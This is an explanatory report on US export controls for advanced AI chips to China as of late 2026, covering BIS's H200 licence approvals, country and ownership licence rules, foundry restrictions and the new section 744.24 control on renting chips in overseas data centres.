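Licence records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to give them to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible committee on request. The committee may publish them if it decides that secrecy is contrary to the national interest. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the H200 records in December 2025. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published applications and decisions from December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history.

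Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 per cent. Nearly 580,000 of these were Nvidia's, and most of the rest were AMD's.

Approval rates varied widely between buyers. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for. Without Alibaba, the overall approval rate rises to about a third. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* adds figures for ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the ride-hailing company DiDi.

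| Buyer | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | since January 2025 |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | no listing reported |
| DiDi | 99,780 | no listing reported |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | since June 2026 |

Tencent's and ByteDance's approvals were split about evenly between Nvidia and AMD, partly through subsidiaries. DiDi's were mostly for AMD chips.

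A buyer may never receive the chips even after a sale is approved. As of 11 May 2026 the records marked the orders "approved, not shipped". Outlook India cites a May Reuters report that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 and none had received any. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

In the three months to October 2026 Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China. That was about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 per cent in the previous quarter, when the Chinese government first allowed purchases. Nvidia has not published the number of chips sold. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would equal 80,000 to 120,000 chips, at most about a fifth of Nvidia's approved total. The tariff would be about $600 million if the customs value matched the selling price.

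### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Most of the criticism concerned who the buyers were. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's list of companies that it accuses of aiding China's military. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review. Meeks said that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

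The dates weaken part of this charge, because only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon added the other three in February 2026, soon withdrew that version of the list, and added them again in June, after the approvals. Tencent's 150,000 chips are still 17 per cent of the total, and officials who approved the other sales after February knew, or should have known, what the Pentagon thought of the buyers.

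The January rule does not bar companies on the Pentagon's list. It relies on the Entity List and on BIS's definition of a military end user, which covers armed forces, police, intelligence bodies and anyone whose work is meant to support military uses. A large internet company can fall outside that definition and still appear on the Pentagon's list, so Commerce could have approved Tencent without breaking its rule. The critics' complaint applies better to the rule itself, which allows two departments to reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

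Other entries raise doubts about the checks. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two fake companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he suspects are fronts for smugglers. The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. Mast did not say that BIS had approved sales to them, only that approval would be a "tremendous concern". Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. If those chips came from licensed shipments, the customer checks failed within months of the first deliveries.

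Commerce defended the process by saying that, under the rule, applicants must meet "significant additional national security-related requirements" to qualify for case-by-case consideration (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). BIS said that it had told Congress about refusals as well as approvals, and that several agencies take part in each decision. Nvidia said that BIS had authorised its shipments, and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said only that it complies with export law.

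Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, thought the approval rate of about one in four showed that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly". The rate does show that BIS limited the number of chips, but it shows little about how carefully officials examined the buyers, since three of the four buyers on the Pentagon's list received all the chips they requested.

### H200 sales as of December 2026

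Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November 2026. She gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress had replaced Huang, who resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that US authorities are investigating for chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang returned 11 days after his resignation was announced.

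Huang still wants to sell chips to China. In his statement to lawmakers on 1 December, he accepted that national security sets some limits, but argued that within them America is "stronger when U.S. companies compete". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in January that China would build its own chip industry whatever the United States did and that American chips would only help it in the meantime. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so Amodei has a commercial interest too.

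US rules still allow licensed sales. Two days after Nvidia announced its halt, Commerce still described the January rule as the basis for H200 licensing. Congress may restrict these sales through the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would provide for congressional review of chip sales. A House committee approved the bill in January 2026. For now, Nvidia's own decision and the Chinese government's restrictions are holding back the remaining H200s that BIS approved. AMD has not announced a similar halt for the MI325X.

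## Rules on destination countries, foreign ownership and chip factories

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence to import chips can buy them through a trader in a third country, have a foreign subsidiary place the order, or design its own chip and pay a factory in Taiwan to make it. BIS has responded with rules on where chips go, who ultimately owns the buyer, and whose chip designs a factory may manufacture. These rules can apply even when the paperwork shows no plan to ship anything to China.

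### Licences by country

The first chip controls required a licence for exports to China, and in October 2023 BIS extended the requirement to many more countries, partly to make it harder to route chips through them. The export regulations group countries by the concern they raise. The chip rules cover groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), except for countries that are also in the more trusted groups A:5 or A:6. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports to about 40 countries then needed a licence. These countries included Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but not Malaysia or Singapore.

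In its last week, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to send the strongest chips anywhere in the world and used exceptions and quotas to sort buyers into three tiers. Companies from 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy freely for use in those countries. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing restrictions. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore, formed the middle tier and faced limits, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expressed in numbers of advanced chips.

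| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any single buyer, without a licence | about 1,700 chips a year |
| All buyers without trusted status, together | 50,000 chips per country |
| The same, if the government signed an agreement with Washington | 100,000 chips per country |
| A company with "national" trusted status | 320,000 chips over two years |
| A company from an allied country with "universal" trusted status | 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country |

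The regulation set its limits in TPP. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the limit for small orders, for example, was 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Small orders did not count towards a country's cap, but licensed purchases did unless the buyer had trusted status. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a company gaining national status would receive its own quota and stop using up its country's. One trusted company could thus buy more than six times as many chips as all the untrusted buyers in its country combined. In return, it had to meet demanding standards for security, ownership, staff and suppliers.

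The scheme gave the US government a say in where the world's largest AI clusters would be built. The White House wanted to keep "frontier training at home", and it offered the doubled cap to governments that aligned their export controls, energy policy and technology security with its own.

Allies and industry objected. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18, and the European Commission immediately expressed concern about the rest. Nvidia was the most prominent corporate critic, according to Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and trade risks. The Trump administration adopted much of the criticism on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations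 with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, but left the text in the regulations. For a year and a half, exporters faced a worldwide licence requirement that BIS enforced for only some countries. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that BIS had not given Congress the required notice of its non-enforcement policy, as Baker McKenzie (2026) reports. That July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Four months later BIS deleted the tiers, the caps, the trusted statuses for data centres and a control on the weights of advanced closed models, and added narrower licence requirements instead.

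### Five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, AI chips have also needed a licence for export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which brings the total to about 45 countries. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the risk that legally exported chips are passed on to a buyer or country without authorisation. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period.

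Officials decide these applications case by case. According to National Law Review, they consider the effect on American security, how well the destination's own export controls work, and how much its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chances therefore depend partly on the Malaysian government. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a less favourable status under the export regulations.

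Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction each month. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing licence exception also remains from the AI Diffusion Rule. It lets private companies receive chips to build or store equipment for permitted customers, which matters to server makers in the region.

The new duty has no national caps and covers five countries instead of most of the world, but for small buyers it is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule, which it replaced. Under that rule, a university in Singapore could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, whereas now it needs a licence to buy even one. The administration complained about "second-tier status" but has in effect given that status to five countries, while exempting their American competitors.

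That difference in treatment is the main grievance in Southeast Asia. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects "delays of months" for new projects by companies with Chinese links. He thinks traders, telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips will suffer too, while those willing to rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected. Lenders may hold back money until they know when chips will arrive. Some data-centre deals in Malaysia had stalled before the rule came out.

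Governments in the region have responded more cautiously. Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*) and said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials carry out checks. Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply.

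Wong also disputed what the trade figures mean. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025, but only 1 per cent of the chips ended up in use there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most chips sold to Singaporean buyers never enter the country, so the revenue share doesn't measure how many chips Singapore takes in or how many are diverted from it. Companies there still arrange a large trade in chips that never pass through Singapore's customs.

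The case for the new duty rests on trade patterns and known cases. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened the rules for China, well beyond what their economies would suggest. Hendrichs says that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years passed through Southeast Asia. But the same lawyers offer another explanation for the imports: Chinese companies could rent chips in the region, apparently lawfully, so data centres there bought chips to serve them. High imports alone are therefore weak evidence of smuggling. A country-wide licence is also a blunt way to limit renting, which the same BIS rule restricts directly through its control on data centres.

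### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates was on the licence list from 2023 because it belonged to group D:4. In July 2026 BIS moved it to group A:5, which would normally have ended the licence requirement, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the requirement for all except approved recipients. These are the government's agencies, the Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned companies and government contractors do not count as agencies.

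G42 and Core42 keep their approval only until 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then or BIS renews it. Others can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The November 2026 rule did not change this arrangement. Unlisted recipients still need a licence, but officials start from a presumption of approval, which does not apply to any of the five newly added countries.

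The Emirati exemption is tighter in one respect than the American exemption in Malaysia or Singapore, because every end user must be on the list. An American company that is not on it needs a licence.

BIS justified its favourable treatment of the Emirates by citing military cooperation, Emirati investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion, and the country's trade controls, which a resident American export control officer helps to monitor. It also called the Emirates a "critical global commercial and logistics hub", though Singapore is a worry for much the same reason. Singapore has also cooperated on enforcement, and let American officials inspect the data-centre company Megaspeed in June 2025. BIS may have good reasons to trust the Emirates more, but its published reasons mostly concern alliance and investment, and only partly the risk that chips leak.

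### Who owns the buyer

Country lists alone would let a Chinese company receive AI chips at an office in an unlisted country. The October 2023 rule therefore requires a licence to send AI chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. This requirement took effect on 17 November 2023.

Suppose a Singaporean subsidiary of a company headquartered in Hangzhou wants 500 H100s for a data centre in Singapore. In early 2023 Nvidia could have sold them without a licence. Since that November the sale has needed one because of where the parent is headquartered, and since November 2026 it has also needed one because the chips are going to Singapore. BIS reviews licence applications for Singapore case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The order comes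 to about 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million at which the control on data centres starts, but the headquarters rule has no minimum.

The same order would fare differently with other owners.

| Owner of the Singaporean buyer | Licence before 19 November 2026 | Licence since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean company | no | yes, case by case |
| A German company | no | yes, case by case |
| An American company | no | no, if the seller reports the sale |
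| A Chinese company | yes, since November 2023 | yes, presumption of denial |

For about a year, it was unclear how the rules applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had made the ownership test for the most powerful chips part of its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, some exporters asked whether the older test had lapsed with it. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to obtain advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

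BIS replied on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that the test had applied throughout. It let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had, but did not define "bona fide". A follow-up in June confirmed that servers containing the chips were covered too. BIS had caused the confusion by moving an old rule into a new one and then suspending the new one in a press release, though a careful exporter could have asked before selling.

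The November 2026 rule reached further into the past. The 2023 text covers chips sent "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says these words have always covered sales in which such a company was the direct or indirect purchaser, even if the chips went to somebody else. BIS says they also covered data centres where such a company was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose violations. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* is scathing about this, since the 2023 rule did not say that renting out chips counted. The dispute may decide whether an operator in Malaysia that built its business on the narrower reading broke the law for three years.

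The ownership test depends on the location of a company's headquarters, which the company can move. BIS therefore wrote the data-centre control to make sellers check for direct and indirect control as well, so that companies cannot avoid it through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The ownership test also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Texas can buy chips for use there.

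### American law in foreign factories

Nearly all of these rules depend on the foreign direct product rule, which brings chips made in Taiwan under American law. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination. Before that, a chip that went straight from Taiwan to a Malaysian buyer could fall outside American law. BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026, so the foreign direct product rule covers the five new countries and any the Commerce Secretary adds later. Under the old scope, BIS would have had to add the five countries to that rule as well. A chip covered by the rule remains under American law after a foreign company builds it into a server.

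The rule also covers technology that a company from an arms-embargoed country has developed for making a chip, if that technology is the product of American software. If a Chinese company designs a controlled AI chip with American design tools, its design files therefore fall under American law, and a factory in Taiwan cannot treat them as a purely Chinese product.

These rules assume that the factory knows what it is making. A contract factory (a "foundry") makes chips from its customers' designs and may never see the finished product. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A year later the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, which Huawei had been unable to order from since 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had placed the order with TSMC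 but denied doing business with Huawei. In one week of January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and published new rules for foundries.

BIS explained in the foundry rule why its earlier warning had failed. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the control thresholds. A customer could also order silicon with just under that many transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful chip. Contracts could forbid the foundry to study the design, and performance is hard to judge from a design file anyway. BIS therefore chose tests that a foundry can check itself or confirm with the packaging company.

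The January 2025 version offered three ways to overcome the presumption that a chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better is a controlled data-centre chip. The foundry could show that the designer was "approved" or "authorised". If the foundry packaged the chip itself, it could attest that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company on an approved list could also make that attestation. BIS did not accept either attestation if the chip was packaged in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

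Approved designers are companies that American agencies have vetted and named. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Taiwan's MediaTek and Germany's Infineon. A designer can be authorised without individual vetting if it is headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country (group A:1 or A:5), has no parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and lets the foundry pass information about it to BIS. BIS meant this status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, to qualify, a designer also had to apply to become approved, and its authorisation would end 180 days after it applied. Companies from arms-embargoed countries cannot become approved, because BIS thinks they would come under pressure to lie to foundries.

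The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count routes for designers that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 or the five new countries. Even if TSMC knows that a Chinese company's phone processor has far fewer than 30 billion transistors, it can no longer use that fact to show that the chip is uncontrolled. The designer cannot become approved or authorised either, so the processor stays classed as a data-centre AI chip and needs a licence. This is consistent with the reported pause in TSMC's shipments to Chinese designers soon afterwards. Designers with headquarters in Singapore or Malaysia can still avoid this classification, but only by getting approved.

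BIS also added a licence requirement, covering every destination, for advanced chips that meet the description of a controlled data-centre chip and come from a designer that is neither approved nor authorised. This severely affects Israel, a close American ally with a large chip-design industry. Israel is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5, so its companies cannot become authorised, whatever their record. Holland & Knight's lawyers expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that have not already won approval. An Israeli start-up with a new AI chip would need a licence before TSMC could ship it even to a customer in Germany, while a German start-up with a similar chip could qualify as authorised, at least for a time.

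BIS justifies such lists by arguing that a foundry cannot reliably tell an honest small designer from a front company, and that partner governments have the legal powers and the incentive to police their own firms. The Sophgo case supports the first point but is weak evidence about Israeli designers, and sorting designers by headquarters places the burden of doubt on companies that nobody has accused of anything. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

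## Renting chips in overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not get a licence to buy Nvidia's H100 could usually rent one instead. It paid an operator in Malaysia or Japan for time on the chips, sent its programs and data there over the internet, and got the results back the same way. The operator had bought the chips openly and kept possession of them. Renting is nearly as good as owning for training a model, because the engineers seldom need to be in the same building as the hardware.

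ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and about a third of the compute suited to training the most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These figures are rough, since they come from the newsletter's own model and in April it had put the overall share at more than a third. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives the example of the Chinese company Moonshot, which according to the White House trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

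### Why renting did not count as exporting

The export regulations were written to control the movement of goods, software and technology. In 2008 a company asked BIS whether they applied to cloud computing, and BIS (2009) answered that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider did not have to ask a customer's nationality. However, Americans still needed a licence to provide computing that they knew would directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and sending controlled software to the customer still counted as an export.

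Five years later a company asked BIS whether it counts as an export when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. BIS again said no, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which exporting the chips themselves required a licence.

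This mattered little until October 2022, when the chips became hard to buy in China. According to Mondaq, BIS warned suppliers in May 2025 to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider trained AI models for companies based in China or another country under an arms embargo, since the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence. A red flag requires a supplier to examine a deal more closely but does not forbid it, and Chinese companies kept renting the chips.

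### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule regulates chip rentals by requiring licences for the hardware. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the controlled chips. The companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

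The data centre can be in any foreign country, even a friendly one, and it makes no difference who runs it. WilmerHale notes that American operators are not exempt, although they are exempt from the new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. No licence exceptions apply, and officials review applications case by case.

The control does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia that it may no longer freely rent in Osaka. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

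A licence duty can also arise long after delivery. If an operator buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. Whoever holds the chips must then get the licence, even if that company had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient in advance that a later change of use may require one. Export law normally disregards a small share of American parts in a foreign-made server under the *de minimis* rule, but Morrison Foerster explains that sellers who know of the prohibited use cannot rely on it.

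No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS reasons that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese shopping site could thus rent 2,000 H100s in Japan to decide which shoes to show each visitor. It would lose the exemption if it used the same chips to write product descriptions, because, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exemption excludes systems that incorporate generative models.

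The exemption is hard to police because the same chips that rank products for online shoppers can train a language model. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 explained that a cloud provider cannot see what program its customer is running. Providers today can record how heavily a customer uses the chips and can write restrictions into contracts, but a customer can break a promise about what software it runs much more easily than one about where a machine is located.

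### Twelve million in chips

A data centre can provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the limit of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), because each H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The 758th chip exceeds the limit by 656 points. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the 334th chip exceeds the limit. National Law Review worked out the figures for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
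|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300, a later Blackwell chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Five racks fit in one row of a data hall and hold few chips compared with the industry's large clusters, which have tens or hundreds of thousands.

The limit applies to how much capacity a company can use at once, no matter for how long. As written, 800 H100s rented for a weekend count the same as 800 rented for a year, while a tenant with 700 could run them continuously and stay under the limit.

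Operators cannot get under the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between buildings, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres". These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one unit, even if the link is only digital. Most large cloud companies build their services this way so that customers need not care which site does the work. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

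The rule does not clearly settle whether to add different customers' computing power together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would use 15.8 million TPP between them, but only about 1.6 million apiece. The answer determines whether a cloud company with many small Chinese customers needs a licence.

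### The customer's customer

The supplier's duty depends on what it knows, which under export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. Under a note to section 744.24, a supplier that wants to show it did not know of a prohibited use is expected to get enough information from the data centre about its customer checks, and to be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

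Exporters have long had to know their customers, but a company that sells servers must now also know whom its customer serves. It does not have to investigate every tenant itself, but it needs evidence that the data centre operator has done so.

If the data centre's operator won't or can't answer, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use until the supplier resolves the red flag. Without this presumption, sellers would be safest asking nothing, and an operator with many Chinese tenants could protect its suppliers by keeping its customer list secret. The rule also burdens honest operators, some of whom have promised their customers confidentiality.

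The word "for" extends the duty further. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the control covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains AI models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training, or provides such models to one. The last condition is so broad that a Singaporean firm seems to meet it if it rents chips to run a chatbot and sells access to a Chinese airline. BIS may not have meant to count all of that firm's chips, but a data centre operator could not safely assume so. The operator would have to know about the sale to count them, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators to need new contract terms that require customers to disclose such things.

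### One order from seller to tenant

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker receives an order for 1,000 B200s from a Japanese operator with a data centre in Osaka. Japan is not among the countries where every AI chip needs a licence, so whether this order needs one depends on how the chips will be used. The server maker asks the operator who will rent the chips, who owns those tenants and how it verified this. The operator replies that Japanese manufacturers will rent 500, a Tokyo software company 200, and the Singaporean subsidiary of a Hangzhou company 300.

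The subsidiary counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent does. Its 300 chips total 10.8 million TPP, below the limit, so the server maker can ship them without a licence. The maker keeps the operator's answers on file and tells the operator that a licence will be necessary if the use changes.

In the spring the subsidiary wants 50 more chips, which would bring it to 12.6 million. Nothing will leave the building, but the operator must now get a BIS licence before giving the subsidiary access. The server maker did nothing wrong, because its liability depends on what it knew at the time of the sale. But if the operator goes ahead and then orders more chips, the server maker will need a licence for the new order.

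The operator could also exceed the limit without renting more chips to the subsidiary. If the Tokyo software company agrees to train a model for a bank in Shenzhen on all 200 of its chips, another 7.2 million TPP is being used for a Chinese company. Neither tenant exceeds the limit alone, but together they reach 18 million TPP. It is unclear whether separate customers count together, so a cautious operator would apply for a licence or turn one of them away. An operator that had never asked the Tokyo company about its clients might not learn about the bank before BIS does.

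In Malaysia, the same order would need a licence at the start whoever the tenants were, because the operator isn't American.

### Services that were already running

BIS requires a data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies to obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's start, by 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue. The 30-day grace period for chips already in transit ends on 21 December 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

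Operators must hold the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it. BIS's normal limit for handling an application is also 90 days, not counting pauses, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting for a decision in February. Meanwhile, it can only prepare to move its Chinese tenants off the chips.

BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although it presumably means the same 12 million. WilmerHale also note that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. If an operator bought its chips lawfully and keeps serving the same tenant, nobody has exported anything and the chips' use has not changed. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would cut the operator off from new chips instead of fining it for the old ones. That may be enough to make a company comply if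 it needs the next generation of chips to stay in business.

### Was it illegal all along?

BIS now reads the 2023 ownership rule, section 744.23, as covering chips for a data centre where a company with a Chinese parent remotely uses more than half of the computing power. It treats those chips as sent "for an entity" with a Chinese parent.

This reading has no minimum size. If a data centre with 400 H100s rents 250 of them to a Chinese company, the company gets only about 4 million TPP, a third of the new limit. But it uses most of the data centre's compute, so under BIS's reading the chips have needed a licence since November 2023. BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, whereas those under the ownership rule face a presumption of denial. A small data centre with one main Chinese tenant may therefore fare worse than a huge one where Chinese companies use a tenth of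 the chips.

BIS has a reasonable argument from the text. "For" is a broader word than "to", and an operator that buys chips to fill one Chinese company's order acts much like a purchasing agent. The 2009 advice does not directly contradict this, because it addressed whether a cloud provider exports anything when it rents out computing power, while section 744.23 covers the earlier sale of the chips to the provider. In the same letter, BIS accepted that an exported computer could carry conditions on who used it over a network. Some machines had been exported under an exception that barred nationals of countries such as Cuba and Iran from using them remotely, and BIS held that this ban still applied when a machine became part of a cloud, unless nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

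The provision itself, however, contains no 50 per cent test. BIS introduced that figure three years later, in its explanation of another rule. In May 2025 BIS also warned that training models for Chinese companies was a red flag that called for further checks, which would have been an odd warning if most of the business were already illegal. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centres "significant but contestable assertions".

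The government's public position in the meantime does not help BIS either. In January 2026 Mike Lawler, a Republican, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, a Democrat, said much the same. Lawmakers do not decide what a regulation means, and they were mostly talking about rental in general. But it is hard to blame an operator in Johor for missing a ban that members of Congress had also missed, even after hearings on the subject.

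On the text alone, BIS may well be right about the extreme case, a data centre built for a single Chinese customer. It has a much weaker case for penalising an operator whose Chinese tenants merely passed a 50% threshold, since no published rule set that threshold.

Companies have to decide whether to disclose past sales before any court rules on this reading of the rules. A company that comes forward can expect more lenient treatment, but it gives BIS the evidence and, in practice, accepts the reading. Nvidia is being cautious about future sales. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report of 17 November that Nvidia will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

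### The question of power, and the bill that would answer it

A second dispute is over whether the Export Control Reform Act, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, allows the new control. BIS has long required licences for goods bound for forbidden uses, so it has precedent for controlling shipments to a data centre that the seller knows will serve Chinese tenants. Its case is weaker when an operator that already owns the chips gives a new tenant access to them. BIS counts this change in end use as a transfer. An opponent would reply that the operator is still renting out computing power, as it did before, and that BIS is really regulating a service provided by a foreign company to a foreign customer.

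WilmerHale has doubts on this point partly because BIS itself had pressed Congress for new powers. Fedasiuk recalls that the Commerce Department considered such a measure as early as the mid-2000s, until its legal office decided the department lacked the authority. He supports the new rule but calls it a major departure.

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that BIS wanted, would add "remote access" to the activities that the President may control. It would define remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee,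 according to Latham & Watkins.

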